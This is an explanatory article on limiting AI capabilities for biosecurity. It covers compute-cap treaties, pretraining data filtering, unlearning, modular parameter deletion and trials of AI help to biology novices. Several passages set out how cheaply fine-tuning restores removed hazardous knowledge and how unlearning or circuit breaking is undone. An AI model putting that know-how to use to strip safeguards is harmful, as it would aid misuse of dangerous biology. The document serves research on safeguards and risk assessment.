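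But loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

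Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of the response, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

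Loss is also much harder to inspect than hardware, because an inspector can count chips but needs access to a model to measure its loss. Comparing losses across companies also requires the same test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft showed that such a comparison is possible by reporting a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, but Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use the data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit.

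### Proposals to cap intelligence outright

Some people want a legal limit on computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, produced a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition of countries would limit the total operations in any training run, using two thresholds that it could change later. Inspectors, who would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, would check what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training new models or only running existing ones. The coalition could also use sanctions, visa bans, and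 export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies.

MIRI's draft deals with efficiency by having the coalition restrict work on AI algorithms that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine the agreement. This may be the only way to keep the numbers in the table from shrinking, but it gives up much of the advantage of targeting hardware. A researcher can work out a good idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips, and nobody can withdraw the idea once it is published. A lasting cap on cognition would therefore also require controlling knowledge.

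Aguirre would cap the computing power that AI systems use in operation as well as in training. A cap on operation would limit how fast a system runs and probably how many copies of it can run at once. The number of copies matters because many ordinary copies may achieve as much as one brilliant system. Aguirre would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would also be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

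A cap on computing power forgoes the benefits of better models. OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics as their loss fell below 0.8, so a cap that kept loss from falling below that level would probably have prevented both. This is the difficulty Bostrom saw in stunting a system by the right amount. Aguirre replies that "Tool AI" could deliver most of what people want, including medical and scientific advances, without combining all three dangerous properties. That is plausible for many uses, but a cap on operations cannot distinguish a tool from an agent. A large model that only designs drugs might exceed the cap while a small, general and highly autonomous one stayed below it. Aguirre's reply therefore depends more on his proposed liability rules and tiered regulation than on the cap.

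Anyone who secretly broke a cap might also gain an advantage over everyone who kept to it. Even supporters of restraint hesitate to go first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to "pace the frontier," but thezvi notes that, according to the company's stock market filing, the call does not describe its own development or release timelines. Aguirre argues that the advantage is illusory because a superintelligent system would take power from its owners instead of giving it to them, so countries have a selfish reason to hold back. This argument works only on leaders who believe it, and a government that expects to control its own system would still be tempted to cheat. MIRI's inspections and sanctions seem better suited to that case.

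The history of export controls gives some reason to doubt that enforcement would be quick. About three years passed between the 2023 rule and the one that explicitly covered rented chips, even though one government wrote both. But Chinese companies never agreed to those controls and had strong reasons to look for gaps. Inspectors inside a country that had signed an agreement would have much better information than an exporter guessing who its customers' customers are.

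Neither proposal could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. MIRI's draft aims to stop further advances but would leave existing models in use, and Aguirre's security features would not affect chips that lack them. People could keep improving the downloaded models with better tools and small amounts of extra training. If open models lag the best closed ones by three to nine months, as estimated, a cap that began today would leave people with models about as capable as the best closed ones were at some point between last March and September.

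## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but its developer can decide what it learns before release. Luuk recommends limits on knowledge as well as on control, though the simulation gave only weak evidence for them. Experiments on real models are more informative. Unlike the studies of general ability, they remove one capability from a model and measure the effect on its other capabilities.

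Developers have four main ways to restrict what a model knows. Data filtering keeps chosen material out of training. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it stops using some of what it learned. A third method concentrates knowledge of a subject in a particular group of parameters, which the developer can then delete. The fourth leaves the model unchanged and blocks its access to search engines and databases.

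All four work on written knowledge. A filter can remove documents that contain facts (very hot water kills yeast) or procedures (a recipe), but tacit knowledge, such as the feel of dough, was mostly never written down. The experiments below mainly test facts, either with multiple-choice questions or by measuring how well a model predicts text on a subject. A low score shows that a model has trouble recognizing the facts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could guide a novice through a procedure. Laboratory trials test that more directly.

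### Filtering out text about biological weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the text and others on versions without material related to biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. A program first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms and passed the rest, about 92% of the total. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which were harmless. This second stage took 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, their "strong" filter did the same, while their "weak" filter used both stages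 and removed about half as much.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, while guessing scores 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

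The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the project, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that general academic scores fell slightly with the strong filter. The researchers were surprised that removing roughly a tenth of the data did so little damage.

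But these models had limited cognitive capabilities to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not train any of the models to hold conversations or act as agents. The models could not plan a long project, so the experiments could not test whether filtering preserves that ability.

### How far knowledge separates from general ability

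Other experiments found the same pattern with different subjects. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. This cut the model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, while preserving its useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%, still well above chance.

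Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. They compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out only the medical tokens, so that a baker's memoir could stay in the training data without its two sentences on treating burns.

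After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

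The effect grew with model size. Larger models usually learn more medicine, but filtering leaves them little to learn from, so they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The same pattern appears in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew. Filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones, though the second figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%.

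Most of the loss in the largest filtered model came from a single family of viruses, the Retroviridae, and some other families showed almost none. Someone who looked only at the average score would overestimate how much the filter protected against.

The experiments show that developers can remove knowledge of a subject with little damage to anything except closely related knowledge. Factual knowledge therefore fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which abilities improve together only because developers pay for all of them. A cap on cognition affects everyone, whereas a restriction on knowledge mainly affects people who need the missing subject, such as researchers designing vaccines.

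Filtering seems much worse at changing how a model behaves than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behavior. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document. If they are right, filtering is also a poor way to limit reasoning, because models practice reasoning on texts about subjects as different as chemistry, law and baking.

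The narrowness of filtering is also a drawback. In the protein experiments, removing some virus families had little effect on predictions for the others, so developers would have to identify each dangerous subject in advance and filter it separately. A limit on cognition would affect even routes to harm that nobody has thought of.

### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment) and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models no knowledge of weapons.

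However, ten thousand steps of retraining is not many. Maiwald and colleagues calculate from the reported running times that such a run would cost about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be the main bottleneck, because the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. This makes filtering more durable for subjects where the facts are scattered or secret than for those with a free public database.

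Unlearning takes less compute than filtering but is easier to undo, because it seems mostly to hide knowledge that filtering keeps the model from learning. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model treated with RMU regained its medical ability after a thirteenth as much retraining as the token-filtered model needed.

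In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed in retraining to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

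| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

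At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed to recover the dangerous knowledge by about 20. General ability declined little, though ability in biology declined somewhat more than with filtering alone. The advantage grew with every increase in model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

In absolute terms, though, the barrier is tiny. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training on 2.09 million tokens would take one H100 about half a minute. With filtering alone, it would take less than two seconds. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 can also mislead, because it compares ways of learning medicine from general text. Someone who retrains a model directly on medical text needs far less computing power than it suggests.

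These figures seem to conflict with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies use different criteria for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measure how well the model predicts medical articles, and a model may pick up their style and vocabulary long before it learns many facts. When they continued retraining well past that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. It matched the token-filtered model, however, so suppression's advantage over token filtering did not last.

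The studies' results also conflict on whether filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models needed more. Both could be right about the models they tested, since Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

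### Biological models and public data

The most realistic tests of filtering have been in biology, where developers already rely on it. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could identify which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity, although it had never been trained on that virus's genome.

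The original model did no better than chance. The retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for a specialized tool. So retraining restored some ability, but anyone who wanted these predictions would do better with the specialized tool. On twelve other viruses that Black and colleagues had held back, the retrained model did not predict significantly better than a control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria. Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could design new sequences, which might matter more. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much ability the filter had removed.

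Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained Evo 2 on some viruses for less than an hour on one H100. They found that what it learned carried over to closely related species it had not trained on, but less well to more distant relatives. A longer run, of about 29 hours, raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations from 0.03 to 0.16. This is close to the correlation for a model whose developers never filtered its data, but both correlations are weak.

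Maiwald and colleagues could measure recovery more precisely because they had trained matching unfiltered models. Even for their largest model, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing time. The retraining data was free, since most protein sequences are public. The researchers suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as filtering it. Their results support this, because the models became good at a virus family mainly by learning from that family. Access controls could protect unpublished sequences, but they would do little about those already in public databases.

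According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them, and retraining a model has historically taken time and expertise. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that AI agents are removing the need for expertise because they can do the engineering for people who lack the skills. If so, one model's cognitive abilities can substitute for knowledge missing from another, and retraining requires only computing power and data.

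### Knowledge that developers can switch off

Filtering training data forces a developer to choose one version of a model for everybody, so a virologist loses access to the same knowledge as someone who would misuse it. Localizing that knowledge in one part of the model could avoid this, because the developer could keep the part for some users and delete it for others. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to do this by controlling which parameters each piece of text can change during training. If text about viruses mainly changes one reserved group of parameters, most of the model's knowledge of viruses ends up there, and deleting the group removes it.

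Reserving parameters for dangerous knowledge also helps when filters mislabel documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A less strict filter would flag fewer harmless documents but let more dangerous text through. Even when text about a dangerous subject is unlabeled, it tends to change the reserved parameters most, because they already specialize in that subject.

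Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version by training a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and deleting its knowledge of biology. The method made general learning about 6% less efficient. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, the same as after strict filtering. After RMU, it took 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Any combination of modules can be switched off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Each version performed much like a separate model trained on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, removing modules worked much better than filtering. After removal, the model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60%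 of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and, like Rathi and Radford, found that removal worked better in larger models.

A company that runs its own model could use these modules to control which users have access to which knowledge. It could give the virology module to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from anonymous accounts, which would greatly reduce the burden on legitimate users. The company would still have to verify the laboratory's identity. If it released the model's weights, it would have to delete the dangerous modules first, because anyone could switch them on.

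Roland and colleagues warn that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily. They have not tested whether the modules stay separate after a developer trains the model to follow instructions, as nearly every commercial developer does. Lisp is easy to isolate because most programmers never use it, but finding weaknesses in software is probably much harder to separate from ordinary programming, since both require understanding how code can fail.

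### Knowledge from outside the model

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had left their reading comprehension intact. Circuit breaking did impair the models' use of supplied text about weapons, so it complements filtering. However, none of the defenses worked against the combination of retraining and supplied text.

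O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the abstract without a model's help. That is a good reply when the answer is in one paragraph, but a weaker one when the answer is spread across 200 papers in four languages, because an agent could read them all and few people would.

The value of filtering thus depends on what other sources the attacker can use. As an invented example, suppose an unfiltered model has a 0.7 chance of supplying the necessary knowledge, filtering lowers this to 0.1, and the attacker has one other source, whose success is independent of the model's. If that source is a poor library with a 0.1 chance of supplying the knowledge, filtering lowers the attacker's overall chance of getting it from 0.73 to 0.19, a drop of about three-quarters. If the source is an agent with a good search engine and a 0.8 chance, the overall chance falls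 only from 0.94 to 0.82, a drop of about an eighth. This is why filtering should help most with an open-weight model that has no search, and least with a capable agent that can search the web.

Companies that run their own models can narrow the gap by controlling search too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult databases of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. This restricts digital access, so it works only while the company controls the connection. People who run an open-weight model can connect it to any source they have, including a folder of papers on their own computer.

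Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Inspecting the training data would give stronger evidence than testing the finished model, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. However, outsiders would need the developer's permission to inspect the data.

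### Whether a strong reasoner can fill the gaps

Bostrom's suspicion that an intelligent system could infer what its developers had withheld now has some experimental support. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained language models on scattered hints about a hidden fact, then asked about it directly. One model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions without writing out its reasoning. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could say whether the coin was biased.

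Identifying Paris is much easier than reconstructing a missing branch of virology, because models have plenty of other information about Paris and there are only so many cities it could be. The experiment shows that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough to keep a model from inferring it, but it doesn't show how often a model could infer a long technical procedure.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this more directly by training their largest filtered protein model further, using only measurements from non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of tests. Permitted knowledge can therefore replace part of what a filter removes, but here it did not replace all of it, and an unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better.

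Reasoning also makes unlearning harder. *REDaCT* (2026) describes an earlier method that left facts it was meant to remove in both the model's written reasoning and its answers. Another method ruined the model's reasoning on 95% to 100% of prompts about the forgotten material. REDaCT monitors the reasoning as the model writes it, cuts it off at the first sentence that reveals a forbidden fact, and steers the model toward a refusal. This kept the reasoning coherent in tests, but the knowledge stays in the model, so the protection lasts only while the provider is running REDaCT.

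None of these results shows how much a leading reasoning model could infer after thorough filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and no training in extended reasoning, and most of the others were smaller, whereas the largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters. A larger model might infer more or less, because filtering leaves larger models further behind in the missing subject, but they are also better at working things out. Researchers could measure this by filtering a harmless branch of science out of a strong model's training data and asking the model to rediscover what was removed, first alone and then with a search engine.

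A model trained on filtered data would probably do better on results that follow from general principles than on facts that someone had to measure. Weapons research includes many failed experiments, and records of those failures may be more useful than the theory. The effect of filtering out these records is more likely to last than the effect of filtering out the theory, as long as nobody supplies the records in the prompt.

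## Randomized trials of novices at the screen and in the laboratory

In two trials from February 2026, researchers gave some people with little biology training access to AI models and others only the internet. In one trial, participants worked on problems at a computer, and AI helped them a lot. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and any benefit from AI was too small to measure reliably. Both trials used models from about the middle of 2025, so the models' age is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

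### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Participants given AI could consult several leading models and compare their answers, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

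One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is widely used to judge whether a model could help someone work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote the test's 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. Test-takers must pick out every true statement in a list to get a question right, so guessing rarely works. The table gives average scores on the VCT and three other tests, where 1 is perfect.

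| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | not reported |

The table gives expert scores for two tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on both, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test that is not in the table, the experts scored 0.325 and the novices with AI scored 0.253.

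The VCT result comes from only ten people. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, but those participants did the coding and long-form tasks. The other ten, who had different backgrounds, took the written and multiple-choice tests, including the VCT, and alternated between having AI and not having it. Alternating prevents differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but ten people are still not a good sample of everyone who might misuse a model.

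### Why one test showed no gain

On Long-Form Virology, a design problem, the internet group did slightly better than the AI group, though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper describing the main method. They think that participants therefore had to read the right source instead of finding it, and that the internet group could read it about as well as the AI group.

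If they are right, much of what AI supplied on the other tests was informational capability, and a single document could replace it. That would be a reason to restrict knowledge, but it would also mean that the restriction is easy to get around. The evidence is weak, however. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, and some models refused to help. Nobody attempted the problem without the paper, so its effect can't be measured. Giving the paper to a random half of each group would have made that possible.

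Novices often seem to have failed to use knowledge that the models could provide. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.492, almost twice as much as novices with AI, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An AI system acting by itself would avoid this problem, at least on tasks it can finish on a computer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, however, novices with AI outscored the best model, 0.278 to 0.211.

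The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty, but safeguards that stopped most people would presumably have drawn more complaints.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The trial, at the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions or teacher. The people who judged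 the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial did not test those safeguards.

Together, the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

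The interval is wide because the work was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help, though it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7% to 62.5%, and was statistically significant. Analyzing only people who stayed can bias a trial if AI affects who leaves, but 64 people stayed in each group.

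After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. The model estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets an early lead in a task will tend to keep it at the later steps.

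### Reading the result as a lack of hands-on skill

Many people concluded from the trial that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices, and some of the results are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

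Other results fit less well. More than half of the internet group grew cells with no mentor and no AI. Experts had expected this to be difficult for novices because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Far fewer people assembled the DNA, a task that begins with analyzing sequences on a computer.

The participants' own reasoning also seems to have mattered. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. If AI could substitute for a person's reasoning, this link should have been weaker in the AI group, but it was about as strong (an odds ratio of 1.84, compared with 1.95 in the internet group). The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

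The trial cannot show whether equipment is a bottleneck, because Hong and colleagues gave everyone a working laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to find. Participants also practiced the tasks separately, so even the nine who completed the core tasks did not show that they could run a project from start to finish alone.

### A recount of who failed and why

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), challenges the idea that most of the failures were physical. SecureBio and the research organization RAND jointly examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable way of joining them, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

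In the original count, nearly everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The recount is based on what each person used in their last attempt.

| AI group, DNA task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
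| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right pieces succeeded (21%), so almost four in five appeared to fail at the laboratory work. On the recount, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable plan. Another 17 people never requested materials.

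The transcripts suggest that many of the bad plans came from the models, which Rodriguez and colleagues found frequently gave incorrect advice. The original paper also reports that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group, but its requests were no more likely to be right. Finishing this task was the only one of the 22 steps at which the internet group did better.

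Good advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, because the 29 people with workable plans were not a random sample. Someone careful enough to notice a bad suggestion may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan, and they present 41% as an upper limit. If all 31 people with bad plans had still failed after getting good advice, the success rate among those who requested materials would have stayed at 12 in 60, or 20%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29 did, it would have been about 25 in 60. Counting only last attempts could also inflate the 41% figure, because someone who chose the right pieces, made mistakes in the laboratory and then tried different pieces would count as having had a bad plan.

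Some people may have made the wrong choice because they asked a vague question or ignored a good answer, rather than because the advice was wrong. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2025 handled badly written requests much worse than those of 2026 do, so part of the problem was communication between the person and the model. Still, among people whose failures the notebooks can explain, bad plans stopped more of them in this task than bad technique did.

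### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. If so, one of the barriers in the trial was a weakness in the models that nobody had designed as a safeguard, and ordinary product improvements removed it.

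Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work. Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs planned complex virology experiments better and much faster with its Mythos and Opus models than colleagues did with only the internet. But Hindustan Times reports that every plan still contained critical errors that would have made it fail. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026 that should test more directly whether newer models help novices finish laboratory work.

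In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that test whether a model can interpret raw results from a biology laboratory, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. The tasks come from real experiments, many recorded as photographs or instrument readings. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, older tests use images that scientists selected for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

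GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In one error, Astra correctly told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples. It also overcounted the bacterial colonies in a photograph by about 12%, missing some real ones and counting some empty spots. OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory.

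These errors matter more for a novice than for an expert. A biologist would probably notice a mislabeled sample, while a novice who needs the model to read the photograph has no independent way to check the label. But the 23-percentage-point improvement from one model to the next suggests that this barrier may not last long either.

### Whether tacit knowledge is a good safeguard

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people concerned about biological weapons should not count on attackers' inexperience for protection. They object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure without missing a step, or to recognize a common failure, takes weeks to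 months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of judgment is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter an international competition in biological engineering. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

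These numbers show that basic skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of how easily someone could learn them alone. Most students have teachers, equipment, and classmates who notice their mistakes, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to avoid all three. The Active Site trial is closer to learning without this support, and its results partly support both sides. Most novices learned to grow cells by themselves within eight weeks, but only about 6% completed all three core tasks.

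Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, is more doubtful that novices could succeed. He told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells" and hoping for the best. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programs, sees a paradox in relying on AI for this, because people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

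The paradox describes the DNA task well but the screen study less well, because novices in the screen study did better the more they deferred to the models. The two results are compatible, since whether trusting a model helps depends on how often it is right. As models become more accurate, novices' inability to check them therefore provides less protection.

The VCT also weakens the claim that troubleshooting cannot be learned from text. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on it without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists, so at least some of this expertise can evidently be written down. The test doesn't measure the ability to notice the problem in the first place, because each question comes with a description of the failed experiment that a virologist chose because it contained the relevant details. A novice at the bench has to decide what to look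 at and what to tell the model.

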